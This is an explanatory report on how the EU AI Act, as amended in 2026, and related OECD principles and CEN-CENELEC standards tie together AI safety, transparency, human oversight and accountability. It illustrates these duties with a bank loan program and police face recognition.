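# Combining AI safety, transparency and human oversight requirements in one governance framework

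## What do safety, transparency, accountability and human oversight mean, and why combine them?

Laws and standards on artificial intelligence (AI) usually place four demands on the organisations that build and use it: their systems must be safe, they must tell people how the systems work, they must let people supervise the systems and step in, and an identified person or organisation must answer for the results. An AI governance framework is the set of rules, procedures and institutions that a government or company uses to put such demands into practice. Governments first agreed on a common text covering all four in 2019, as non-binding principles. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made the demands binding in Europe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

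A bank loan shows what each requirement involves. A software company trains a program on past loans. The program uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, then recommends whether to grant the loan. A loan officer reads the recommendation and decides.

Under the amended EU AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the software company is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. A bank that builds such a program for itself is both provider and deployer.

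The program is also a high-risk system, one that must meet the Act's full set of requirements because of its use or the product it is part of. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses whose deadlines the amendment postponed. The human oversight duty for these uses now starts on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

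### The four requirements

In ordinary product law, safety is mostly about preventing injury. AI rules use the term more widely, so it can also cover a loan program that injures nobody. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as essentially product safety law, but notes that high-risk systems sold on their own, rather than as part of a physical product, mainly endanger fundamental rights such as the right to non-discrimination. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It gives no formula for combining them, so somebody has to judge whether a program that wrongly refuses many small overdrafts is riskier than one that wrongly refuses a few mortgages.

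Safety also depends on how a system is used. Providers must state its intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use, and the Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, a branch manager might run small-business applications through a program built for consumer loans. Testing the program on consumer loans provides little evidence of how it performs on small-business applications.

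No provider can remove every error. The risk that remains after protective measures is the residual risk. Article 9 of the Act, in the original wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to reduce this risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the loan program, this could mean retraining it on more self-employed borrowers, then sending borderline cases to a person, then warning the bank about the remaining errors.

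Transparency means giving information to a stated audience, and which information is worth giving depends on that audience. Two hundred pages of test results are of little use to an applicant who has been refused, but a regulator who receives only a one-paragraph notice can verify almost nothing.

| Audience | Information in the loan case | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The public | That banks use such programs, and what the programs can and cannot do | Debate about whether banks should use them |
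| The affected person | That a program took part in the decision, and which factors weighed most | Correcting wrong data, contesting a refusal |
| The deployer | Intended purpose, error rates, groups for whom the program is unreliable | Using the program only where it works, briefing loan officers |
| The regulator | Technical documentation, test results, logs of individual decisions | Checking what the provider and the bank claim |

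The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the clearest international statement of what the public and affected people should be told. It recommends that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. They should also get a plain explanation of the data, factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". Separately, they should get the information they need to challenge an output that harms them, and that qualification does not apply here. A bank could therefore argue that it cannot explain its model's inner workings, but it would still owe a refused applicant enough information to dispute the result.

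Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop a system while it is in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. That person needs training and enough authority to overrule the system.

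Banks could arrange human oversight in several ways. A loan officer may approve every decision ("human in the loop"), or the program may decide small loans by itself while an employee monitors the pattern of refusals and can halt the program ("human on the loop"). An auditor may check a sample of last quarter's decisions for errors. This comes too late for an applicant who has already lost a house purchase, but it can expose patterns that are not visible in single cases. The bank's board, a regulator or a court can also provide oversight, and can decide that the bank should not use the program at all. TechDispatch treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because the person can still act before the output takes effect.

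The same briefing warns that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve the outcome. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. A loan officer who approves whatever appears on the screen meets neither definition.

One reason officers sign is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Article 14* (European Commission) names this tendency and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of it. Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of doing so.

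Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must explain what was done and bear the consequences. In the loan case, the provider would normally answer for the program's quality and the bank for its use. The OECD likewise ties accountability to each organisation's role and to the context. The wrong person can also be held responsible. TechDispatch uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. A loan officer with ninety seconds per file and no power to change the model could easily end up in that position.

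### Why the requirements depend on one another

Suppose the provider runs its program on the files of past borrowers who repaid in full. The program would have refused 4% of the salaried borrowers and 15% of the self-employed. The provider cannot close the gap completely, so it reports both figures in the instructions for use that it gives the bank. The bank tells its loan officers to read the accounts of any self-employed applicant the program recommends refusing. An officer does so, overrules the program and enters the reason. The system logs the recommendation and the final decision. If someone later complains, the bank and the regulator can find out who knew what and who made the decision.

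So testing finds the system's limits, disclosure passes them on, an overseer acts on them, records show what happened, and accountability attaches to the record. A break at any point weakens everything after it:

- If the provider never tests self-employed borrowers separately, it has no warning to give, and the officer sees a confident refusal with no reason to doubt it.
- If the provider tests but does not pass on the result, the officer is in the same position, although somebody upstream knew.
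- If the officer receives the warning but lacks the time or authority to act, the applicant gets the refusal anyway.
- If nobody keeps a record, the bank cannot show whether the officer checked the accounts, and the provider and the bank can each blame the other.

Suppose testing, disclosure and oversight each work nine times in ten for any given flaw, and that they fail independently. All three then work in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of cases, so more than a quarter of flaws get through even though each step looks reliable on its own. Independence is also a generous assumption, since a provider that tests carelessly probably also writes poor instructions.

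The AI Act contains the same dependence. In the European Commission text, human oversight particularly targets risks that remain after providers have applied the other requirements, and overseers should understand the system's capacities and limitations. They can hardly do so unless someone has measured those limitations and told them the results.

The chain leaves out that information also travels backwards. A loan officer may notice a fault that no test revealed, and under the Act's definition of post-market monitoring, the provider collects such experience and decides whether to correct the system. Accountability also has an effect before anything goes wrong, because a provider that expects to answer for errors has a reason to look for them. Each requirement also has some value without the others. An applicant may deserve an explanation even when the refusal was correct, and good design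 may make a system safe enough that constant supervision adds little. The dependence between the requirements is a strong reason to design them together, but a weaker reason to put them all in one statute.

### What a single framework can mean

People who call for "a single framework" can have at least four different things in mind.

Some people may want one law to cover all these requirements. The AI Act comes close, since it applies across sectors, whereas many earlier proposals would have covered one field at a time. But its opening recitals, which Smuha reprints, preserve existing rights under data protection, consumer and employment law, so a refused applicant may have claims under several statutes.

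People who call for a combined framework may want one risk-management process in which an organisation identifies harms, tests for them, chooses safeguards, assigns overseers and revisits the results. The OECD similarly recommends a systematic approach to risk at every phase of an AI system's life. A bank can use one such process to comply with five laws, but it can also comply with a single law through separate processes in five departments that don't share information. In that case, the test results may never reach the people who train the loan officers.

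A combined framework could also let the provider document the system's purpose, tests and limits once, then use the same material for the regulator's file, the bank's instructions and the applicant's explanation. This would save work and make contradictions easier to spot, but any error in the shared material would spread to every audience.

Or they may want one regulator, which the AI Act does not create. Smuha explains that each member state designates a national supervisory authority, which can consist of several regulators, that a European AI Board coordinates the national authorities, and that the European Commission monitors the rules for general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks and go into many systems. The bank in the example may also deal with a financial supervisor and a data protection authority, and a single agency can enforce several laws.

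The common process probably matters most for keeping the chain intact, because it gets each test result to the person who needs it. A law can require such a process, but the provider and the bank have to run it.

### Where the combination came from

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on 22 May 2019, after a group of more than 50 experts met four times to help prepare it. A month later, leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the wider text on 3 May 2024. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out.

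Its current version has five principles:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which also covers fairness and privacy
3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

The OECD describes its AI principles as "complementary" and asks readers to consider them as a whole. Human oversight falls under two of them rather than having its own. The human rights principle covers the capacity for human agency and oversight, as a safeguard against risks such as misuse. The safety principle, as revised in 2024, deals with the ability to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The same revision moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle. Traceability here means keeping track of data sets, processes and decisions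 so that people can later analyse an output or answer an inquiry about it.

On 8 April 2019, six weeks before the OECD acted, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission had set up the group in 2018, and the group received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The guidelines list seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. After a pilot that ran until December 2019, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers and published it in July 2020.

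The two texts sort similar material differently. The expert group made oversight a separate requirement and put traceability under transparency, while the OECD split oversight between two principles and put traceability under accountability. The proposed themes for the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance put safe AI in one cluster and transparency, accountability and human oversight in another. The same log of a loan decision could fall under any of these headings, which is a practical argument against giving each heading its own department.

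The expert group also expected the requirements to conflict. For example, a complex model may make fewer wrong refusals than a simple one but be harder to explain to the people it refuses. The guidelines tell developers to identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the trade-off openly, weigh it by the risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document the reasons for their choice. Whoever makes the choice must be accountable for it, and if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form.

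All of this was voluntary, and in 2018 the Commission had no plan for a new regulation. According to Smuha, it changed course because the expert group pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations demanded mandatory duties and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and a draft law in April 2021. The final Act states that its common rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account, and it includes much of their list. Providers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but no separate duty on societal and environmental well-being.

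## How does the EU AI Act tie the requirements together?

The EU AI Act sets out its requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 8 ties them to the provider's risk management system. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, providers must take their risk management system into account when deciding how to meet each requirement, along with the AI system's intended purpose and the state of the art. How accurate or explainable a loan program has to be therefore depends largely on the risks the provider has found, since the Act sets no fixed figure for either.

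### The provider's path through the Act

A provider starts with risk management, a process that Article 9 requires it to repeat for as long as the system exists. The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, take into account what it learns from systems already in use, and adopt measures to address the risks. It also has to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it fixed in advance. The provider of the loan program should therefore set its limit for the gap between salaried and self-employed borrowers before measuring that gap. Otherwise, it could measure an 11-point gap and then set the limit at 12 so that the system passes.

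*Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) analysed this article in the Commission's 2021 draft, which had much the same structure. Schuett describes a loop in which the provider assesses a risk, adds measures if the risk is too high, and assesses it again. The provider must do this at least twice, once during development and once before deployment. A provider that cannot reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level has to stop, although this is not explicit in the article.

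Article 9(5) puts safer design first, then control measures, then information and training. Schuett likens this order to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. The loan case shows why the order makes sense. A program retrained on more self-employed borrowers treats them better even if nobody at the bank is paying attention. Sending borderline cases to a loan officer helps only if the officer reads the file properly. A warning in the instructions helps only if somebody at the bank reads it and passes it on, and the officer remembers it at the right moment. On Schuett's reading, providers can call the remaining risk acceptable only after carrying out every step to the required standard, so a warning cannot replace a design change that the provider could have made.

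Article 10 requires the data sets for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, with regard to the people on whom deployers will use the system. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people's safety or rights, and correct them. This can conflict with privacy, because a provider needs some data on ethnic origin to find out whether its program refuses more applicants of one ethnic origin, and EU data protection law restricts its use.

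The Act itself settles this conflict in Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must control access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. The 2026 amendment moved these conditions from Article 10 and extended the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, without requiring these groups to look for bias.

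Articles 11 and 12 require two kinds of record. Under Article 11, providers must draw up technical documentation before they put the system on the market, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether it meets the requirements. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically, so that the provider and the deployer can spot risks and monitor how it works. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but they must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Someone who challenges a decision after a year may therefore find full documentation of how the system works in general but no log of what it did in their case. Bank customers are probably better off than most, because banks must keep the logs with their other records under financial services law.

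Article 13 then brings the results together in the instructions for use. Providers have to include:

- the accuracy they measured under Article 15
- the circumstances that could lead to the risks they examined under Article 9
- the oversight measures they chose under Article 14
- where relevant, how deployers can collect and read the logs under Article 12

This is the closest the Act comes to writing the chain from testing to oversight into law. But providers must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so a provider might try to leave out the 15% figure for self-employed borrowers. The duty to report known circumstances that may endanger fundamental rights has no such qualification, so the provider could hardly leave out the gap if it affected applicants of one ethnic origin.

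Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can effectively oversee. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, such as a screen showing which factors drove a recommendation, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain files. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

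Article 14(2) gives overseers a role in addressing every risk, but "in particular where such risks persist" despite the other requirements. Oversight therefore focuses mainly on risks that better data, design and testing could not remove. If a provider leaves an avoidable flaw in a lending program, loan officers at every bank that buys it will spend their limited time catching the same error. The wording also makes it hard for a provider to excuse a badly tested program by pointing to the person who approves each decision.

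The arrangement is circular, though. Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup for risks that remain once the provider has met the other requirements. Article 14 is also a backup for risks that remain after the other requirements, including Article 9, have been met. In practice the provider has to repeat the assessment. It estimates the risk that remains after design and testing, decides what the overseers should do about it, estimates how much they will catch, and only then judges whether the result is acceptable. So the provider needs to know how well loan officers catch errors. Article 9(6) requires tests to show that the system complies with all the requirements, which on a natural reading include effective oversight, but neither article describes a test with actual loan officers.

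Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It covers attacks on training data, inputs designed to mislead the system and, for systems that keep learning, feedback loops. If the loan program refuses most self-employed applicants, few of them get the chance to repay a loan, so the next round of training data contains even less evidence in their favour.

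Article 17 requires the provider's company to have a written quality management system with at least 13 elements. These include design control, testing, data management, the risk management system, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The last element is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. In the loan company, this framework could specify who gives the test results to the person writing the instructions. Smaller companies may have simpler arrangements, but they must still provide the same level of protection. A bank that builds its own program can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules for financial institutions, but it must still set up risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting under the AI Act.

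### What passes to the deployer

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep the logs under their control, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. This duty is separate from the applicants' right to an explanation.

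The provider designs the oversight and the deployer staffs it. Article 9(3) limits the provider's task to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Suppose the bank gives its loan officers ninety seconds per file. If the instructions require ten minutes on every file from a self-employed applicant, the bank is breaking its duty to follow them. If they require only "review by a loan officer", the bank can probably claim that it complies, at least with that duty. Providers have to consider the training and context they can expect at the deployer, so a careful provider would specify the time. But requiring ten minutes per file makes the program more expensive to use, and therefore harder to sell.

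Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank therefore has to describe how and how often it will use the program, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how oversight will work, and what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval under this article.

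The 2026 amendment made this assessment easier. Deployers may now refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office has to provide a questionnaire. The bank must still base the risk section on what the provider told it and describe oversight according to the provider's instructions. An omission in those instructions can therefore lead to gaps in the bank's staffing, monitoring and impact assessment.

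### The "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4)

Article 9(4) addresses, in general terms, the conflicts between requirements predicted in the 2019 ethics guidelines. When providers choose risk management measures, they must consider how the requirements interact, "with a view to minimising risks more effectively while achieving an appropriate balance" in carrying out those measures.

Suppose a provider is choosing between a simple and a complex loan model to assess 10,000 creditworthy applicants. The simple model wrongly recommends refusing 300 of them, but loan officers can see the reasons for its recommendations and catch half of these errors, so 150 remain. The complex model makes only 200 errors, but officers cannot follow its reasoning and catch just 10% of them, so 180 remain. A provider that compared accuracy alone would choose the complex model, even though the simple one leaves fewer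 errors after review. This result depends on how many errors the officers catch. If they catch only 30% of the simple model's errors, 210 remain and the complex model is better.

The final text of Article 9(4) does not rank the requirements or give a method for finding the balance. The Commission's draft required providers only to give "due consideration" to the interactions. Schuett records that the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, proposed adding the words about balance. He also found that the draft gave providers no guidance on weighing risks and benefits, and that they could not rely on research in AI ethics either, because trade-offs such as the one between fairness and privacy remained unresolved there.

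The article sets limits on this balance. It concerns how providers carry out the measures, so they cannot trade away a whole requirement. A very accurate program that cannot keep logs still breaks Article 12. The balance should also help to minimise risks, which makes it hard to defend on grounds of cost alone. Within these limits, much of the trade-off depends on how the Act's qualifying words are interpreted: an "appropriate" level of accuracy, "sufficiently transparent" operation, and a system that people can "effectively" oversee.

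Providers must also document their choice. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopted to meet the requirements. An authority can therefore examine the provider's reasons, but Article 9(4) contains no criteria for judging whether they are good enough.

### Strict and lenient readings of Article 9

In a related dispute, lawyers disagree about how much the final text relaxed providers' duty to reduce risk. The 2021 draft required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Under the final text, they must do so "in as far as technically feasible" and need to identify only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and someone must judge the remaining risk "acceptable".

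Suppose that retraining the loan program would cost the provider €400,000 and would spare applicants losses of €300,000. On a strict reading, the provider must retrain it, and would have to even at €5 million, because retraining is technically feasible and Article 9 sets no limit on the cost of safer design. On a lenient reading, the provider need not retrain it in either case, because retraining costs more than the harm it prevents. Supporters of the lenient reading can point to the words "acceptable" and "appropriate" in Article 9, and to Article 1, which lists support for innovation among the Act's purposes. Safety law in other fields offers a middle position, under which a company must reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The provider would then have to spend the €400,000 but not the €5 million.

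The wording supports leniency more clearly for finding risks than for reducing them. "Reasonably" limits which risks a provider has to find, while the limit on safer design is technical, with no mention of money. The lenient reading also requires somebody to put a price on discrimination. But providers can nearly always make a system slightly safer with more data and testing, so a provider that took the strict reading literally would never finish. "Acceptable" therefore has to mark a stopping point. The middle position seems the most workable, although it does not appear in Article 9.

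It is also unclear whether a useful system may carry more risk than a less useful one. Schuett thinks that a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it, but that providers cannot simply apply their own appetite for risk, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. However, Article 9 mentions risks but never benefits, whereas EU law on medical devices expressly provides for weighing the two. A tool for detecting cancer and a tool for awarding staff bonuses might therefore face the same test of acceptable risk.

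The Act's cross-references create a narrower problem. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks the provider identified for intended use. Read literally, this means the provider must estimate what happens if a branch manager runs small-business applications through a consumer loan program, but need not do anything about it. Article 9(5) refers to all the risks the provider identified and evaluated, and Articles 13 and 14 both cover foreseeable misuse, so the broader reading, which requires measures against misuse too, fits the Act better. No court has had to choose between any of these readings, because the duties do not apply yet.

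### A worked example: remote biometric identification

The articles are most closely linked for remote biometric identification. Such systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Act bans the police from using them in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for abduction victims. It classifies their use on recorded images as high-risk.

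Suppose the police take a face from a shop's security camera after a robbery and compare it with a million photographs. If the system wrongly matches only one photograph in 100,000, the search will still produce about ten false matches, which can lead officers to innocent people.

The provider must identify wrongful arrest as a risk (Article 9), check that its data represents the people the police will search for (Article 10), and measure the error rate (Article 15). It reports that rate in the instructions for use, where Article 13(3)(d) also requires it to describe the oversight measures.

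Article 14(5) prescribes one of those measures for this kind of system. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The provider's measures must ensure this, for example through software that withholds the name until two officers have each logged in and confirmed the match.

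The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose an officer wrongly confirms a false match one time in five. One officer would let through two of the ten false matches on average. Two officers working independently would let through an average of 0.4 per search, or two in every five searches. If the second officer sees the first one's verdict and simply agrees, the figure goes back to two per search. Requiring two confirmations also means the police lose some correct identifications. If each officer recognises a true match nine times in ten, both will confirm it only 81% of the time.

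Article 12(3) also requires the system to log the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match and, in point (d), the identity of the people who verified the result. If the police arrest the wrong person, a court can find out who confirmed the match. Under Article 26, the police force, as deployer, must train the officers who verify matches and give them authority, keep the logs, and note each use in the police file. It must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. When it searches for a particular suspect or convicted person, it needs authorisation from a court or similar authority, which it must request within 48 hours at the latest. It doesn't need this authorisation when it first identifies a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

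The requirements fit together well so far, but the two-person rule has an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. One argument for the exemption is practical, since a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night, and a search for a missing child may be too urgent to wait for a second. Yet these authorities can also arrest, detain or deport the person the system identifies. A private company that uses face recognition to refuse people entry to a building would still need two people to confirm each match.

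The exemption also weakens the record. Article 12(3)(d) requires the log to identify the people who verify results under Article 14(5), so where national law has lifted that duty, it is unclear whom the log must name. The police still may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output, and they must still assign competent people to oversee the system. But a single officer glancing at the screen might satisfy the first condition, and Article 14(5) does not require national law to replace the second officer with another safeguard.

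### What the requirements consist of

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) measured how much of Articles 8 to 15 deals with the dangers of AI and how much with procedure. They split the articles into 111 candidate requirements, then removed permissions, duties on the Commission, introductory phrases and Article 8 itself, which left 87. Four AI engineers and researchers independently sorted these into requirements that address a risk specific to AI, requirements to set up or run a process, and requirements to produce a document. A vote weighted by each rater's confidence decided the final category.

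| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Logs | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Instructions to deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

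Only 27 of the 87 requirements, or 31%, address an AI-specific risk such as biased data or automation bias. The other requirements can still help address such risks. None of the 18 requirements in Article 9 names one, yet together they oblige providers to look for all the reasonably foreseeable ones. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act leaves this search to providers and names only a minimum. They found, for example, that none of the 27 requirements explicitly covers distribution shift, in which conditions change after training. A recession would cause such a shift for a loan program if it changed which borrowers repay, and the provider would have to anticipate this without help from the text.

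Test results reach the loan officer through the documents that Article 13 requires. The article has 14 documentation requirements, but that count doesn't show whether anyone reads the instructions or whether they improve decisions.

The categories are somewhat uncertain. The raters worked at the same institution and were not lawyers. They agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Schnitzer and colleagues also used the original 2024 text. The amendment has since moved the conditions for using sensitive data out of Article 10, so a new count would give slightly different figures.

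### When the duties start, and what applies already

The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the duties in Articles 17, 26 and 27 now start on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as programs for credit assessment or biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the amendment gave providers 16 more months for the first group and 12 for the second. In its recitals, the European Union explains that it delayed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the harmonised standard on quality management had appeared by then. For systems in products, the Commission can also limit some duties where product law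 already protects people equally well.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's rules on such systems apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, putting a single unit on the market by then is enough to qualify. A company that sells its loan program to one bank in November 2027 can still sell the same program to other banks in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception avoids forcing companies to rebuild products that are already in use, but it could discourage improvements. A provider might decide against redesigning its program to treat self-employed borrowers more fairly, because the change could make the program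 subject to the full set of requirements.

One duty that bears on oversight, in Article 4, has already been in force since February 2025. It requires providers and deployers of all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, to take measures on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. They originally had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples, and together with the member states it must support companies' efforts.

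According to the recitals, the change responds to reports from companies and other stakeholders that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and burdened smaller firms in particular. The old wording was not very rigid, but it did require a company to aim for a result. A bank, for example, can now probably comply by offering its staff a suitable course, whether or not they learn much from it.

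The amendment did not change Article 26, so from December 2027 the people who oversee a high-risk system will need the necessary competence as well as training, and training that does not make them competent will not be enough. Until then, the softened duty in Article 4 is the only one in the Act that requires a bank to prepare its loan officers for this oversight.

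## How do technical standards turn the duties into checks?

The AI Act requires that a system's accuracy be "appropriate" and that people can "effectively" oversee it, but it sets no test for either. A loan company checking whether its program complies will mostly turn to harmonised standards, the European technical standards that experts write at the Commission's request.

### How a standard gains legal force

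CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and in 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the coming Act. The request, which the Commission revised in 2025, covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The committee drafts each standard, the national bodies collect public comments and vote, and the Commission checks the result against the Act. If the Commission approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

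From then on, the standard gives a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that authorities must accept that a system built to the standard complies with the Act unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's request for the standards limits this presumption to the legal requirements that each standard covers, and an annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which articles. A loan company that follows the logging standard therefore gets no presumption that its system meets the human oversight requirements.

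Companies do not have to use the standards. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that providers can prove compliance in other ways and stay responsible for meeting the Act itself. But if a company that sells loan programs tests its oversight screen by the method in an official standard, an authority that doubts the result has to show what is wrong with it. A competitor that invents its own method has to persuade the authority that the method is sound, with little more than the word "effectively" in Article 14 to argue from. Most companies will prefer the first position, so in practice their engineers will work from the standard rather than from Article 14.

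The EU Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

### One document becomes three

JTC 21 first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, part 1 of a standard called the "AI trustworthiness framework" (EN 18229). ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, has all three subjects in its title and shows that a comment period closed in November 2024. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) registers a new part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight", which shows that the committee had separated logging from the other two subjects by March 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of part 1 that went out for public comment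 in May, covers only logging. Transparency then got its own document, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as part 2. The version of part 3 that the German standards institute DIN published in August covers only human oversight.

The catalogue entries give no reason for the split, but the European Commission's criticism may have prompted it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that they had found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. A single document on three articles of the Act could easily have drawn all of these criticisms. Logging was probably also easier to finish. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that an international standard,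 ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical groundwork on logging, so the European committee mainly has to connect it to the Act.

Because of the split, the logging draft went out about three months before the oversight draft, and the Commission can now approve each part as soon as it is ready. The split also gave human oversight its own requirements, which run to about 14 pages.

The drawback of the split is that a provider has to combine the parts itself. Parts 1 and 3 each have a section on what to write in the instructions for use, so the loan company must merge them into one set that a bank can follow. If part 2 comes last, the company could for a time hold a presumption of conformity for its logs and its oversight measures but not for the information that overseers depend on. References between standards can also become outdated. The draft standard on risk management still cites part 1 under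 its old title, as the document on logging, transparency and human oversight, although part 1 now covers only logging. CEN and CENELEC can correct this before publication, but they will have to keep checking for such errors as long as the parts change separately.

### What part 3 would require

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows how the committee wants providers to plan oversight. They would identify risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to step in before harm occurs. They would then select and document measures from three categories:

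- retrospective review, such as an auditor checking a sample of last month's refusals
- alert-triggered intervention, such as a warning that sends a file to a loan officer
- continuous monitoring, such as an employee watching the system while it runs

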